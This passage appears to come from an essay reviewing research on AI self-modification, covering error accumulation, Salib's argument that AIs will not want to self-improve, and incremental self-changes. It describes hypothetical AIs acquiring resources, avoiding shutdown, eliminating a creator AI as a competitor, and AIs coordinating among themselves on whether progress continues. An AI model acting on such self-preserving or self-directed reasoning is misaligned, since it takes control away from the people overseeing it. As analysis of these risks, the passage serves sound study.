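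These are worst cases, and in the model an agent can make any modification at any time while nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. But their result shows that limiting the error at each step doesn't limit the error over a long run. It also suggests that regular correction from outside matters more than making each step slightly smaller.

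### An AI that declines to improve itself

A system that understood these risks might refuse to change at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons it threatens people. The new AI may have different goals, and almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

An AI that gives a more powerful AI a copy of its own goal may still end up in conflict with it. In one of Salib's examples, an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. A more powerful AI with a copy of that goal would get credit only for its own paper clips, so it would have a reason to eliminate its creator as a competitor. The first AI could try to make both of them serve literally the same goal, or rewrite its own code instead of building a second system, but Salib thinks it would still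 face most of the difficulties that people have in aligning AI.

Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that can improve itself will go ahead if it doesn't see the danger, but will wait if it does and can't yet align a successor. Salib considers the second case more likely, since people of ordinary intelligence can understand the danger but nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will pause around human level if the decision is left to AIs. He also thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

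Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has no such reason for caution, because it knows exactly what each modification will do. Salib's AI lacks that knowledge, which makes it closer to any real system. But his argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals of its own and some control over whether the work goes ahead. Current models help build their successors when asked, so either they lack such goals or those goals don't stop them from helping.

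Salib's argument is also weaker for small changes. An AI that would never hand over to a much more capable successor might accept a faster search routine, then a better memory, then a new way of choosing what to learn, if it could check after each change that its goals were the same. But the changes might also have altered the check it relies on.
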